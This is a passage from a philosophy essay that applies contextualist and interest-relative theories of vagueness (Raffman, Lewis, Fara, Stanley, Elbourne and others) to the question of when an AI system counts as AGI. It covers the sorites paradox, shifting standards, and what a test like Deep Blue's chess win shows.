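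Raffman therefore distinguishes external from internal context. The external context includes the comparison class and the topic, and everyone in a conversation can share it. The internal context is the psychological state that disposes a particular person to judge one way or the other. Two people who share an external context can have different internal contexts, and so different extensions for the same word. Delia Graff Fara's *Shifting Sands* (published as Graff 2000) makes the boundary depend on the speaker's purposes and interests.

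This gives contextualists an answer to the sorites paradox. They say the principle that a tiny difference never matters is false, because in every context the word stops clearly applying at some point. But when we compare two neighbouring cases, we notice their similarity and become disposed to treat them alike, which moves that point away from the pair. We believe the principle because every pair we check seems to confirm it.

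### Ten models

Imagine ten AI models, each slightly better than the last in every respect that matters for AGI. Models 1 to 3 are clearly not AGI, Models 8 to 10 clearly are, and the meaning of "AGI" doesn't settle whether Models 4 to 7 are. Suppose also that anyone who compares two neighbouring models directly will give both the same verdict, though a realistic series would need far more than ten steps for this to hold.

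Ana tries the models in order. She calls Models 1 through 6 "not AGI." Model 7 impresses her, and she calls it and the remaining three "AGI." An onlooker might object that Model 7 is hardly better than Model 6, so Ana must be wrong about one of them.

A contextualist can defend all ten verdicts. While Ana was judging Model 6, she was disposed to call Model 7 "not AGI" too, so the line lay between Models 7 and 8. When she switched at Model 7, the line moved back to between Models 4 and 5, and she would have called Model 6 AGI if asked again. So every verdict was true when she gave it, and at no time was Model 7 AGI while Model 6 was not.

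The scoreboard version gives the same result if Ana is talking to a colleague who accepts what she says. Her remark about Model 6 sets a standard by which similar models are not AGI either. Her remark about Model 7 conflicts with that standard, so once her colleague accepts the Model 7 remark, the Model 6 remark comes off the score.

Ben tries the same models in the opposite order. He calls every model from Model 10 down to Model 5 "AGI", then switches to "not AGI" at Model 4. After switching, he would now call Models 5 and 6 "not AGI" too.

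| Stage | Verdicts given | Models that count as AGI at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, before switching | Models 1 to 6 are not AGI | 8 to 10 |
| Ana, after switching | Models 7 to 10 are AGI | 5 to 10 |
| Ben, before switching | Models 10 to 5 are AGI | 4 to 10 |
| Ben, after switching | Models 4 to 1 are not AGI | 7 to 10 |

Ana and Ben gave opposite verdicts on Models 5 and 6, although they knew the same facts and used "AGI" with the same standing meaning. They differed because each verdict depended partly on the state of mind, or the score, that their earlier verdicts had produced. By the time they reached Model 5, Ana had said "not AGI" four times and Ben had said "AGI" five times.

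Contextualists need only claim that people switch at different places on different runs, which Åkerman thinks is reasonable to expect of any competent speaker. They don't have to claim that people stick to their first verdict, as Ana and Ben did. Someone might get bored with saying "not AGI" and switch early, and only experiments can show whether sticking or switching early is more common.

People who have followed AI release by release are roughly in Ana's position. Ben's position is less common, but someone who started with one of the latest models and only later tried older ones would be close to it. The visitor from 1995 is in neither position, because they have seen none of the models in between.

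### Does the content move too?

Before the switch, Ana said that Model 6 was not AGI, but afterwards she would have said that it was. Contextualists disagree about whether her second remark would contradict the first.

According to indexical contextualists, such as Soames, it would not. An indexical is a word like "here", whose standing meaning gives it a different content in different contexts. Someone in Oslo who says "It is raining here" does not contradict someone in Cairo who says "It is not raining here", because they are talking about different places. On this view, "AGI" also has a different content before and after the switch. On the non-indexical version, the content stays the same and only the extension shifts. Some philosophers treat tense this way. They hold that "The shop is open" has the same content at noon and at midnight but is true only at noon.

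The choice affects how we should describe Ana and Ben if they argue about Model 5. On the indexical version, they are talking past each other, like the people in Oslo and Cairo, though they won't feel that they are. On the non-indexical version, Ben asserts what Ana denies, but each may be right relative to their own context. The scoreboard makes both descriptions a little less awkward, because once Ana and Ben are in one conversation, they have to agree on a common standard before either verdict can stand. They may then really be arguing about which standard to adopt.

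### Why standards might rise more easily than they fall

Lewis noticed that raising standards in a conversation "goes more smoothly than lowering". This asymmetry could help explain why context would push standards up, as they are supposed to go in the AI effect, rather than scatter them at random.

Lewis's main example comes from the philosopher Peter Unger, who argued that hardly anything is flat. You say that the pavement is flat. Unger gets you to agree that your desk is flatter, then points out that nothing can be flatter than something flat, so the pavement is not flat. He can then use the same argument against the desk by finding something flatter. Lewis answers that Unger is "changing the score on you". The comparison with the desk draws attention to bumps that were too small to matter before, and the standard of flatness rises to take them into account. Lowering the standard again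 is harder. For reasons Lewis said he did not know, a remark that is acceptable only by a lower standard seems slightly wrong even if nobody objects, while raising the standard seems commendable even when it gets in the way of the conversation.

People can argue about AGI in the same way. One person says that a model can do whatever a graduate can do. Another replies that the model can't remember what it learned yesterday, and from then on AGI requires memory. If the first person said "Never mind the memory," it would sound like special pleading. If every conversation started from the standard the last one reached, the standard would keep rising, and we could explain the AI effect without supposing that anyone was prejudiced against machines.

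That condition is doubtful, since the score of a conversation normally lapses when the conversation ends. For a standard to keep rising over decades, people have to carry it from one conversation to the next. They could do this through articles and lists of benchmarks, but those would then account for much of the drift, and Lewis's observation would explain only the direction of each step.

How readily standards rise may also depend on the definition of AGI. Linguists distinguish relative adjectives such as "tall" from absolute ones such as "flat". According to *Vagueness and linguistics*, once we fix how finely we are measuring, "flat" is no longer vague but "tall" still is. A perfectly flat surface has no bumps, so anyone who finds a bump has a reason to withdraw the word, whereas there is no such thing as being perfectly tall. Demis Hassabis's requirement that AGI have all the cognitive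 capabilities humans have makes "AGI" resemble "flat", because any missing capability is a reason to withdraw the term. Requiring only "most cognitive tasks" makes it more like "tall", and a person who uses that definition can admit another failure without changing their verdict. If so, we should expect standards to rise most readily among people who started with a strict definition.

Two experiments from 2025 cast doubt on the asymmetry itself. In *Meaning adaptation in the discourse dynamics of imprecision*, Wu and Aparicio showed people pictures of objects such as a nearly empty bottle. Each participant judged whether the bottle was empty, discussed it with a chatbot presented as another participant, and then judged it again. The chatbot called the bottle empty in one experiment, with 58 people, and not empty in the other, with 57. In both, the odds that a participant agreed with the chatbot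 were a little more than double what they had been at the first judgement. So people lowered their standards about as readily as they raised them. The lowered standards held up after the conversation, while the raised ones partly slipped back.

The experiment covered a few minutes of talk about everyday objects, and participants had nothing at stake, including their reputations. Still, "empty" is an absolute adjective like "flat", so Lewis's asymmetry should be strongest for words like it. The public record on AGI does not show a steady rise either, since OpenAI's wording went from "outperform" to "at human level". Lewis's observation may explain why the sceptic so often has the last word in a particular argument, but it is not enough to explain a drift in one direction over many years.

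### The limits of a contextualist defence

Speakers can move the line only among the borderline cases. Ana may put it anywhere from just below Model 4 to just above Model 7. If she denies that Model 8 is AGI, she has either misjudged what the model can do or changed what she means by the word. A contextualist therefore can't defend people who, as in Tesler's saying, define intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Their line keeps moving, and it will eventually exclude a machine that can do everything a person can.

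So a contextualist can defend some of the people who raise their standards but not others, and must know which systems are clear cases to tell the two groups apart. Contextualism doesn't identify the clear cases. People are free to call GPT-6 Astra AGI or not if it is like Models 4 to 7, but not if it is like Model 3 or Model 8. To find out which it is like, we have to look at what Astra can do and at what "AGI" means, which people were already arguing about.

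A contextualist also can't use a verdict from one context to refute a verdict from another. After Ana switches, she can truly say that Model 6 is AGI, but she can't conclude that she was wrong before. Lewis argued against Unger that someone who says, under the raised standard, that the desk is flatter than the pavement doesn't contradict the person who earlier called the pavement flat. He compares them to two people who give different times of day, both correctly, because they speak at different hours. Unger had also given no reason to prefer the new context to the old one, and a standard that is hard to lower again isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

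Both sides in the dispute over AGI break this rule. "In 1995 you would have called this AGI" does not show that a person who now says otherwise is wrong. Likewise, someone who has raised the standard can't say that people who applied the word under the lower standard were mistaken. The two verdicts conflict only if they are based on the same standard. We could ask today's sceptic to judge the machine by the standard of 1995, or the visitor from 1995 to judge it by today's. Using the same standard matters most when someone made a prediction under the older one.

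### Acceptable or true?

Åkerman doubts that Ana's verdicts were all true, and thinks it is enough that they were acceptable. It may be acceptable to say that I like your new jacket even if I don't. Similarly, if someone forces Ana to give a verdict on every model, including models she has no proper grounds to judge, we can excuse what she says about the borderline ones without supposing that the extension of "AGI" moved and made it true. To be competent with the word, she only has to be reliable about the clear cases.

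He makes a related point about the sorites paradox. Raffman's psychology explains well why we think neighbours always belong together. When we notice how similar they are, we become disposed to judge them alike. But this explanation doesn't depend on the extension shifting with the disposition, and that shift is what the contextualist has to establish.

A contextualist might appeal to open texture, arguing that if the meaning of "AGI" and the facts about Model 6 leave its status open, nothing could make Ana's verdict untrue. But a case can be open without anyone having the authority to close it. Perhaps nothing, including the context, settles whether Model 6 is AGI. In that case, neither "Model 6 is AGI" nor "Model 6 is not AGI" is true, whenever Ana says it. Åkerman notes that open texture is compatible with this possibility. Contextualists need open texture, but they also need a reason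 to think that the speaker's judgement settles open cases.

If Åkerman is right, Ana may really have contradicted herself about Model 6, and we could no longer claim that she and Ben were both right. But she did only what a competent and honest speaker would do, so we could still clear her of moving the goalposts in bad faith.

Extensions that shift so easily, without anyone noticing, may also spoil ordinary reasoning. The argument "Model 5 is AGI; Model 6 is AGI; so both are AGI" looks valid, but if the line can move between sentences, each premise could be true when the speaker utters it and the conclusion false. Rosanna Keefe and Roy Sorensen have pressed objections of this kind. Shapiro replies to Keefe in *Vagueness and Context* that the criticism assumes too narrow a conception of context sensitivity, as though every context-sensitive word had to behave in the same way. Contextualists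 can also say that we usually keep the context steady for the length of a short argument. But the more they rely on this, the harder it becomes to explain the sorites paradox by shifts that nobody notices.

### Stanley's argument from ellipsis

Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, uses verb phrase ellipsis to argue against contextualism. In verb phrase ellipsis, a speaker leaves out a verb phrase that the hearer can supply from what came before, as in "John likes me and Bill does too." The omitted words are "like me", and "me" has to refer to the same person in both halves, so the sentence can't mean that Bill likes you. Stanley generalises that an indexical such as "me" keeps its content when the speaker omits it and the hearer fills it in.

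We can restate the sorites argument so that the vague word occurs only once: "If Model 10 is AGI, then Model 9 is too, and if Model 9 is, then Model 8 is," and so on down to Model 1. If "AGI" is an indexical, its content has to stay the same throughout. But this version is as tempting as the one that repeats the word every time, so a shift in content can't explain why it is tempting.

Raffman replied that vague words are not indexicals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she offers this sentence as a better model: "That elephant is big, and so is that flea." The speaker says "big" only once, yet it covers different sizes for the elephant and the flea, which shows that a context-sensitive word can shift across an ellipsis. But the shift comes from comparing elephants with elephants and fleas with fleas, and contextualists themselves distinguish this from vagueness.

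Elbourne (2019), in *Vagueness, contextualism, and ellipsis*, argues instead that Stanley's generalisation is false even for indexicals. In one example, someone says very slowly, "Sarah likes the current government and … Mary does now." Sarah is a conservative and Mary is a revolutionary communist, and during the pause the communists seize power. The natural interpretation is that Sarah likes the old government and Mary likes the new one, so the content of "current" has changed inside the ellipsis. In another example, a motor-racing commentator begins to say that Jones is the current leader just as Smith overtakes: "Jones is the current leader and … well, wait, now Smith is!"

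These examples do seem to break the general rule, which is all Elbourne needs to block Stanley's argument. But in both, the hearer learns from a dramatic event that something has changed, and the speaker marks the change with "now". Nobody who recites the chain of models notices anything of the kind. A contextualist who takes up Elbourne's reply still needs to give some reason to think that "AGI" can shift without speakers noticing. In any case, as Åkerman points out, Stanley's argument threatens only the indexical version of contextualism, because on the non-indexical version the content never shifts.

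### Holding the context fixed

The simplest objection to contextualism is that a word remains vague even when we hold the context fixed. Åkerman's basketball example shows that this is true when we fix the comparison class, but contextualists never identified vagueness with dependence on a comparison class. Elia Zardini's version targets the special factors that contextualists do rely on. Applied to the ten models, it would run: "Model 10 is AGI relative to the current standings of the relevant contextual factors, and if Model 10 is, then Model 9 is too," and so on. The "relative to" phrase is supposed to hold fixed everything that could move the line, yet the argument still seems to lead to the conclusion that Model 1 is AGI.

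Elbourne doubts that the phrase holds anything fixed. Nobody knows exactly what the relevant factors are, and they operate below the level of awareness, so we can hardly set them by mentioning them. The phrase also contains the word "current", which can itself shift. Åkerman suggests that the words we use to pick out the context may be vague too, in which case some context sensitivity would remain.

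Åkerman and Greenough (2010) set out to answer the objection that gives their paper its title, *Hold the context fixed, vagueness still remains*. They sketch two replies, which lead to very different kinds of contextualism. One of them, Epistemicist Contextualism, draws on the view that vague words have exact boundaries which nobody can discover. On this kind of theory, fixing the context would fix the boundary without showing us where it is, so Ana's standard for AGI would still seem blurred to her even if it had stopped moving. The drawback is that we have to believe "AGI" has a hidden exact boundary in every context, which many philosophers find incredible.

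According to Åkerman's *Review of Diana Raffman, Unruly Words*, Raffman eventually gave up the claim that vagueness is a form of context sensitivity. In her later theory, a vague word has several permissible stopping places within a single context, however narrowly we define it. For example, a competent speaker going through a series of ages from 60 down to 20, judging which are old for a ballerina in 2024, may stop saying "old" at 33, at 32 or at 31 and a half. These choices are arbitrary, and speakers who make different ones cannot accuse each other of a mistake.

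On this later theory, Ana and Ben could draw the line in different places even in the same context and the same frame of mind. Ana could stop saying "not AGI" after Model 6 and Ben could stop saying "AGI" after Model 5, because both uses of the word are permissible. Someone who moves the line among the borderline cases would then have even less to explain, since they would not have to point to any change in the situation.

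## Interest-relativity: standards that depend on purposes and expectations

Delia Graff Fara's theory does let speakers cite their purposes as a reason for shifting the standard. She published it in 2000 under the name Delia Graff. She did not discuss AI, so applying the theory to AGI is again an extrapolation.

Fara's paper begins with an example about coffee. If Smith wants a cup of coffee to wake him up, a single grain can't matter, so it seems that whenever n grains are enough for his purposes, n − 1 grains are enough too. That principle leads to a sorites paradox. But if Smith wants to outweigh twenty quarters with coffee grounds on a very sensitive balance, one grain might make the difference, and the principle no longer seems plausible. The phrase "enough for Smith's purposes" is the same in both cases, but the purpose differs. Fara suspected that much of the vagueness of language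 comes from the vagueness of what we want.

### Significantly more than a norm

According to Fara, "John is tall" means that John has significantly more height than some norm. We can write her analysis of "John is tall for a basketball player" roughly like this:

height(John) !> norm(height, basketball players)

The sign "!>" means "is significantly greater than". Measuring John gives us only the left-hand side. We still need to know which norm the speaker has in mind and how big a difference would be significant.

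People can judge members of the same group by different norms. Someone who calls a 20-year-old dog "old for a dog" may be comparing its age with the age dogs usually reach, while someone who says the same of a 14-year-old dog may mean only that it is past the age of good health.

What counts as significant depends on our interests. In another of Fara's examples, a casting agent needs an actor to play Yul Brynner, who had no hair, and turns a man away because he isn't bald. The next day the agent is casting Mikhail Gorbachev, who had some hair, and tells the same man that at least he's bald. The agent compared him with men in general on both days, so a change of comparison class can't explain the different verdicts. They differ because the man's remaining hair mattered only for the Brynner part.

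On this theory, "tall" can keep the same content while its extension changes. Once the norm and comparison class are fixed, a speaker who calls someone tall always attributes the same property, being significantly taller than the norm. Who has that property can vary with our interests even if nobody grows or shrinks.

"AGI" is harder to analyse than "tall" because it is a noun. Adjectives come with a dimension, such as height or cost, but nouns generally don't. Fara analysed "heap" only in part. She said a heap must be arranged like something we could produce by pouring, which rules out a pyramid of soup cans. She concluded that each noun would need its own analysis, and Kennedy also found it unclear how the theory extends beyond words that come in degrees. One possible analysis of "AGI", based on the phrase "roughly human-level", is that a machine is AGI if its abilities, over a broad range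 of tasks, do not fall significantly short of a human's. Human ability is then the norm, and our interests determine which shortfalls are significant.

### Four constraints

Speakers can't choose standards at will. Fara lists four constraints that any standard has to satisfy, though together they still leave some choice.

| Constraint | Fara's example | Possible counterpart for AGI |
|---|---|---|
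| Clear cases | "Blue" must apply to a clear afternoon sky, and "green" can never apply to the sun | A pocket calculator is never AGI |
| Relations | Anyone at least as tall as a tall person is tall | Any system at least as good as an AGI in every relevant respect is AGI |
| Coordination | Nobody is both rich and poor, and it must be possible to be neither | No system is both narrow and AGI, and a system could be neither |
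| Salient similarity | Two men of nearly the same height, seen together, are both tall or both not tall | Two nearly equal models, compared directly, are both AGI or both not AGI |

Fara took the first three to be uncontroversial but thought the fourth needed a defence. Suppose you are in an airport, describing two suspicious-looking men to a friend. Both are a little over five foot eleven, and one is just noticeably shorter than the other. If your friend asks whether they are tall, you have some freedom to answer yes or no, but you can't answer that one is tall and the other isn't.

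The constraint applies only when the similarity is salient, meaning roughly that people are paying attention to it. A teacher who divides a class into two basketball teams by height can then correctly say that the tall children are on the first team. This holds even if the shortest child on that team is almost exactly as tall as the tallest child on the other, because nobody is comparing those two.

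Fara disagrees with Soames here. When people in a meeting agree that their company's model is AGI, her theory doesn't require a rival's similar model to count as AGI too until somebody compares the two.

### The same for present purposes

Fara explains why attention matters with another story about coffee. A small child watches her make a pot and points out that a few grains have fallen from the scoop. Fara doesn't replace them, because the amounts with and without those grains are "the same for present purposes". The amounts still differ, and she insists that her purposes can't change that. But replacing the grains would take time, and she probably wouldn't notice the difference in the coffee, so discriminating between the two amounts isn't worth the effort.

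She then applies this to height. If two heights are the same for present purposes, one can be significantly greater than the norm only if the other is too. Given what "tall" means, either both people with those heights are tall or neither is. The similarity constraint therefore follows from the meaning of "tall" together with our interest in saving effort.

Telling two things apart takes effort only if both are live options, as the two amounts of coffee were. Examining a neighbouring pair in a sorites series makes both members live options, so the line can't fall between them. It can still fall between another pair that we are ignoring. In Fara's words, "the boundary can never be where we are looking". Raffman had reached a similar result by supposing that the speaker's state of mind flips, but Fara appeals only to the effort of telling two things apart.

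Fara (2008), in *Profiling interest relativity*, defended the theory against Stanley. In one example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, someone who wants to be efficient is choosing a cherry tree for the yard. Discriminating between two trees of nearly the same height works against that interest, and more so while the person is actively considering both. According to Hyde and Raffman (2018), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, Fara also conceded that her earlier description had been misleading. Our interest in efficiency stays the same. The boundary shifts because we consider different things, which changes what would best satisfy that interest.

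Stalnaker (2018), in *Diagnosing Sorites arguments*, accepts Fara's central idea but asks what puts the boundary in one place rather than another. He compares the boundary to a street magician's pea, which is never under the cup we choose but must be under some particular cup. Fara thought it was a brute fact that there is a least height that counts as significantly more than the norm. Stalnaker finds it hard to believe that while we compare the 17th and 18th people in a line, something about that moment places the boundary between, say, the 29th and the 30th. The same doubt arises for AGI, because while engineers compare two of this month's models, an exact boundary would have to lie between some other pair of possible models that nobody has in mind.

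He prefers a reply that Fara considered but did not adopt, which is that a vague word sometimes has no coherent application. Suppose Alice asks Bert to bring her the blue books from a shelf where the colours run from blue to green. If there is a clear gap in the colours, Bert knows which books to bring. But if the colours change gradually all the way along, Alice has not asked for any definite set of books.

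A very large gap separates a chatbot from 1995 from the best systems of 2026, but a historian who lines up every release and every internal version in between will find no gap that large. If Stalnaker is right, the historian's question "Which version was the first AGI?" may have no answer, even if the first system clearly wasn't AGI and the last one clearly is.

### New models and their predecessors

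Companies usually present a new model's scores beside those of the model it replaces, which makes the similarity between the two models salient. If the improvements are small and make no difference to what the reader wants to do, Fara's theory implies that either both models are AGI or neither is. People who had decided the old model wasn't AGI would then have a respectable reason to say the same of the new one.

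But they would have an equally good reason to conclude that the old model had been AGI all along. The similarity constraint requires the same verdict for both models, but doesn't favour the earlier verdict. To explain why people keep saying "not yet", we also have to assume something else, such as that they treat the old verdict as settled and match the new one to it. Åkerman's objection to Raffman applies here too, since noticing the similarity may explain why people judge the models alike without making their judgement true.

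The constraint also weakens when small differences become valuable. Two models may count as the same for someone who wants help with emails, but not for a company that will save a billion dollars if the error rate falls from 2% to 1%. Like Smith with his balance, the company can classify two very similar models differently because it gains more than it loses by telling them apart. So the theory predicts that casual users will group each model with its predecessor more often than people with a lot at stake will.

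### What people expected

Some norms depend on what a speaker expected. Fara imagines seeing her young nephew at a family gathering for the first time in months and saying, "Derek, you're so tall." She knows he has always been short for his age and still is. She means that he is significantly taller than she expected, given his height when she last saw him.

People may use "intelligent" in the same way. Someone from 1995 who expects a computer program to break down after two sentences, then talks with one for an hour, will probably call it intelligent. Someone who uses such a program every day expects it to talk and isn't impressed. Neither has to be wrong about the machine, because they are comparing it with different expectations. As people's expectations rise, the same feat no longer exceeds them. This may be one reason GPT-4.5 attracted so little attention when it passed the Turing test.

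This explanation clears some people of inconsistency, because a remark about expectations is a weaker claim than it seems. Fara never told Derek that he was tall for his age. If he hasn't grown by the next gathering, she won't exclaim again, but she won't be taking anything back. Similarly, people who once marvelled at a chess program may never have meant that it was as intelligent as a person.

The appeal to changing expectations doesn't cover people who named a different norm. Béchard's friend predicted that people in 1995 would call today's systems "humanlike", which compares the systems with human beings, not with anybody's expectations. If someone did say that in 1995 and later denied it, getting used to the machine could explain the change of mind, but it could not make both verdicts true. Nor does the appeal cover the usual form of the AI effect, in which people say that the task never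 required intelligence, because that doesn't follow from their no longer being surprised that a machine can do it.

### One system and four purposes

Suppose a company has built a system that does most office work about as well as a trained employee. It can also find and exploit flaws in software faster than almost any specialist. But it carries nothing over from one session to the next unless someone gives it written notes. Four people with different purposes ask whether it is AGI.

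| Who asks | What the verdict is for | What matters for that purpose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract lawyer | Deciding whether a payment is due | Whether the system passes 50 of the 100 tasks that the contract lists; it passes 49 | Not AGI |
| A safety evaluator | Choosing precautions before release | How much harm the system could do in one session | AGI |
| A labour economist | Estimating how many office jobs firms will cut | Whether firms can replace staff with it; notes make up for its poor memory | AGI |
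| A cognitive scientist | Comparing machine minds with human ones | Whether it has every major human ability, including long-term memory | Not AGI |

The economist and the scientist best illustrate Fara's theory. They agree about what the system can do, and both compare it with human beings. But the system's forgetting is a significant shortfall only for the scientist, because it makes a major difference to a theory of the mind and is only a minor inconvenience for a firm. If "AGI" is interest-relative, both verdicts can be true.

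The lawyer's verdict is a less convincing example. Once the parties have agreed on 100 tasks and a pass mark, the standard is no longer vague, so the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Their interests mattered earlier, when they chose the tasks and decided they needed a line sharp enough for a score of 49 to fail and 50 to pass.

The evaluator's verdict may be about which precautions to take rather than what "AGI" means. If a mistake could be disastrous, applying the precautions for AGI can be sensible even if the system has only a 10% chance of being AGI. The evaluator can do this without calling the system AGI, just as a bomb squad can treat a suitcase as a bomb without believing that it is one. Fara's story about the spilled coffee supports this distinction. Given her purposes, she could behave as if the two amounts were the same, but her purposes did not make them the same.

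Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues on other grounds that people must say what they want a system for before they can say whether it is AGI. Majumdar writes the claim that a system is AGI as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is the family of tasks it might face, the distribution μ weights each task by how likely it is to come up, Π is the performance measure, and B is the budget of computing power, memory, time and other resources. Majumdar holds that if a speaker leaves these out, the claim is undefined rather than false.

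The economist and the scientist would fill in T and μ differently, which explains their disagreement without a theory of vagueness. With Majumdar's notation, a reader can see exactly what changed between two claims. But the notation doesn't determine which tasks to choose, and a purpose is a natural reason to choose some over others.

Whichever account we prefer, a verdict reached for one purpose is a poor guide for another. If the evaluator calls the system AGI because of the harm it could do in an afternoon, a government shouldn't infer that millions of office workers are about to lose their jobs.

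### Better machines and the human norm

Even if "intelligent" meant "significantly more intelligent than machines normally are", the standard might not rise whenever machines improved. Fara asks us to suppose that a freak accident kills all the tall basketball players, so that the average height of the players drops sharply. The tallest survivor doesn't thereby become tall for a basketball player, and we could truly lament that none of the remaining players is. She concludes that what is normal for a kind of thing doesn't depend only on the members that exist at the moment.

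The same should hold in the other direction. If fifty much taller players joined the league, the existing players would not all immediately stop being tall for basketball players. Likewise, when a company releases a much better model, older models don't automatically become unintelligent for machines.

There may be no settled norm of intelligence for machines. Fara notes that it sounds odd to call something "blue for a book", because books come in so many colours that none is typical. AI systems range from spam filters to agents that prove theorems, so "intelligent for an AI system" may sound nearly as odd.

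Still, the norms for some machines do change over time. A computer that was fast in 1995 is slow today, and people who call it slow aren't accused of moving the goalposts. Fara's example shows that a norm doesn't have to follow the current average immediately, but the norm could still catch up over the years.

AGI is different because most definitions, including those in OpenAI's charter, Google DeepMind's levels and the psychometric definition of 2025, compare machines with people. If the norm is the ability of a well-educated adult, it should stay the same as machines improve. Someone who says "That isn't AGI, all software can do that now" has replaced the human norm with a machine norm. This is a serious objection to using Fara's theory as a general defence of rising standards for AGI.

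A defender of rising standards could answer that the human norm is less fixed than it looks. Majumdar calls "human-level" a sociological comparison, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks for comparing them. Access to tools matters most here, because if we compare a machine with an accountant who uses the latest AI, every improvement in AI also raises the human standard. We can avoid this by specifying an accountant with a pocket calculator, or one working in 2020. So the objection succeeds against anyone who has specified the people and the tools they may use.

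A second answer is that the norm can stay fixed while more shortfalls become significant. When people used chatbots only to answer single questions, it hardly mattered that the chatbots forgot everything afterwards, but forgetting matters a great deal now that companies want AI agents to run projects for weeks. Human memory, the norm here, hasn't improved, and the machines' memory may not have got worse. As machines improve, people find more ambitious uses for them, and weaknesses that used to be harmless become significant.

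This seems to be the best defence of rising standards that Fara's theory offers. A critic who relies on it should be able to name the new use and explain why the machine's shortfall matters for that use. The defence fails if the machine has no shortfalls compared with the specified people, because it would then be AGI whatever anyone wanted to do with it.

### Whose interests count

Fara called the question of whose interests determine what is significant "delicate" and tried to avoid it as far as possible, but she returned to it when discussing borderline cases. Suppose we join two people who disagree about whether a car is expensive. We may not know whether to consider the interests of one of them, both of them, or anyone who might want to buy the car. Fara suggests that we feel inclined to say there is no fact of the matter because we are uncomfortable giving one person's interests special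 weight.

When an AI laboratory says that its system is AGI and its critics say that it isn't, we have to ask whose interests count. Suppose first that each speaker's own interests count. Then both sides may be right, and they don't really disagree. The laboratory could also make its announcement true by choosing suitable purposes, since, as Stalnaker points out, we can to some extent decide what our interests are. It might decide, for example, that all it wanted was a machine for writing software.

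We could instead count only the interests that both sides share. This would prevent the laboratory from choosing purposes to suit itself, but there may be too few shared interests to settle the question. Stalnaker sees no reason to suppose that the people in a conversation will always have interests that determine where the line falls. If they don't, the laboratory and its critics can truthfully say only that the system is a borderline case.

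The example of the car buyers suggests a third possibility, that the interests of everyone who will rely on the verdict should count. For a public announcement about AGI, that would include workers, investors and governments. They want different things, as the economist and the scientist did, so there might be no single answer for all of them. The laboratory would at least have to say for which purposes its system counts as AGI.

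No matter whose interests we count, we should exclude an interest in hearing a particular answer. If Smith wants to make coffee, that purpose helps determine how many grains are enough. If he has bet a friend that there are enough grains in the jar, he has a strong interest in the answer "yes", but the bet doesn't change how many grains he needs for coffee. A company that would profit from announcing AGI also has an interest in a particular answer, as does a critic whose reputation depends on denying it. Fara doesn't draw this distinction, but without it her theory would let people make a verdict true by wanting it to be true.

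### A system that stops being AGI

Suppose a company finishes a model in 2027 and never changes it. At first, people want it for jobs that take a few hours, and for those jobs it has no significant shortfall. By 2029 they want it to manage projects for months, and its poor memory has become a serious problem. On the interest-relative analysis, the model could be AGI in 2027 and not in 2029, even though it is the same model and humans are no more capable than before.

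Stanley explains that, on Fara's view, a vague term keeps its content throughout a sorites series, but we evaluate statements containing it at different times, and their truth-values can change from one time to the next. Since the content stays fixed, his argument from ellipsis doesn't refute Fara. But Hyde and Raffman report that he also doubts that vague words express interest-relative properties. This doubt is easy to share, since whether a mountain is tall seems to depend on the mountain and perhaps on other mountains, and we don't expect it to stop being tall when climbers' interests change.

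Fara's 2008 clarification partly answers this worry. If our standing interest in efficiency never changes, the mountain's status doesn't depend on our hobbies. But it still depends on which heights we are considering, and that can change much faster than our hobbies. A borderline model might then stop being AGI within a day because our attention had shifted.

A better reply is that things often lose a property without changing in themselves. A sprinter stops being the world record holder when someone else runs faster. In Fara's example, "expensive" can stop applying to something although all costs stay the same. The result seems strange for AGI only if we assume that being AGI depends entirely on what is inside the machine. A definition that mentions human beings already makes it depend partly on how the machine compares with them.

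Majumdar's definition has the same consequence. Suppose a system counts as AGI if it succeeds on at least 95% of tasks, weighted by how often they come up. One system fails on tasks that make up 4% of the total. If users start to ask for those tasks more often, so that they make up 6%, the same system's success rate falls to 94% and it is no longer AGI. Majumdar proves that in some cases an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks is enough. In this example, that is true of a system with a success rate of exactly 95%. A system that fails on only 1% of tasks would still count as AGI after any change that raised its failure rate by less than four percentage points. The clear-case constraint gives similar protection on Fara's theory, since changing interests can reclassify only a system that was fairly close to the line.

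How people talk about the past is a rough test of whether they treat "intelligent" as interest-relative. The owner of an old laptop may say, "This used to be a fast computer." The laptop runs at the same speed as ever, but its owner now wants to run more demanding programs. We would expect people to talk this way if "fast" were interest-relative. If "intelligent" worked the same way, it should be equally natural to say that Deep Blue used to be intelligent and no longer is.

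People seldom say that. In the cases that Prospect described, they decided that the software had *never* been AI. We would expect someone to say "never" if they were applying today's standard to the past, or if they thought they had found out something about the machine. Fara's theory therefore fits a speaker who says, "It was AGI for what we wanted in 2027," better than it fits most people who show the AI effect.

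## Learning that a test was a poor sign of general intelligence

Someone who says that Deep Blue was *never* intelligent may mean that winning at chess turned out to be a poor test of intelligence. They can drop the test without changing their standard for intelligence.

Passing a driving test makes someone a licensed driver by definition, but it is only a sign that they are a safe driver. If a town learned that people who trained on a simulator passed easily and then crashed more often than anyone else, it could replace the test without changing its mind about what safe driving is.

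### What a test can be for

Someone who says "A machine that passes this test is AGI" may be giving a definition, stating a sufficient condition or offering evidence. If the sentence is a definition, any machine that passes is AGI no matter what else it can't do, and anyone who later asks for more has redefined the term. If it is a sufficient condition, it is a factual claim that any machine that passes has the broad, roughly human-level ability that "AGI" stands for, and a single machine that passes without this ability refutes it. If it is evidence, a pass only makes AGI more likely. One misleading pass doesn't refute the claim, but people should trust the test less afterwards.

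A test is a better sign of general intelligence if machines without it rarely pass, but nobody could observe how often they would until machines began passing. For centuries, the only grandmaster-level chess players were humans who could also hold a conversation and cross a street, so people had only ever seen strong chess alongside general ability. A test that works well on people can therefore work badly on machines, just as a driving test would be a poor measure of driving ability for a robot that had memorised the route.

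People seldom say in advance whether they consider a test only evidence of general intelligence, so it is easy to claim afterwards that it was never meant as more. Marcus and Brundage did say so, agreeing that success on eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence for generality. For older tests, we usually have to infer the speaker's view from what they wrote at the time.

### Hofstadter and Deep Blue

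Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter considered whether chess programs would ever be able to beat anyone. He thought some might, but that they would have general intelligence rather than being exclusively chess players. He imagined one turning down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, though Kasparov won the match 4–2. An improved version won the rematch in May 1997, 3½–2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second but could not hold a conversation.

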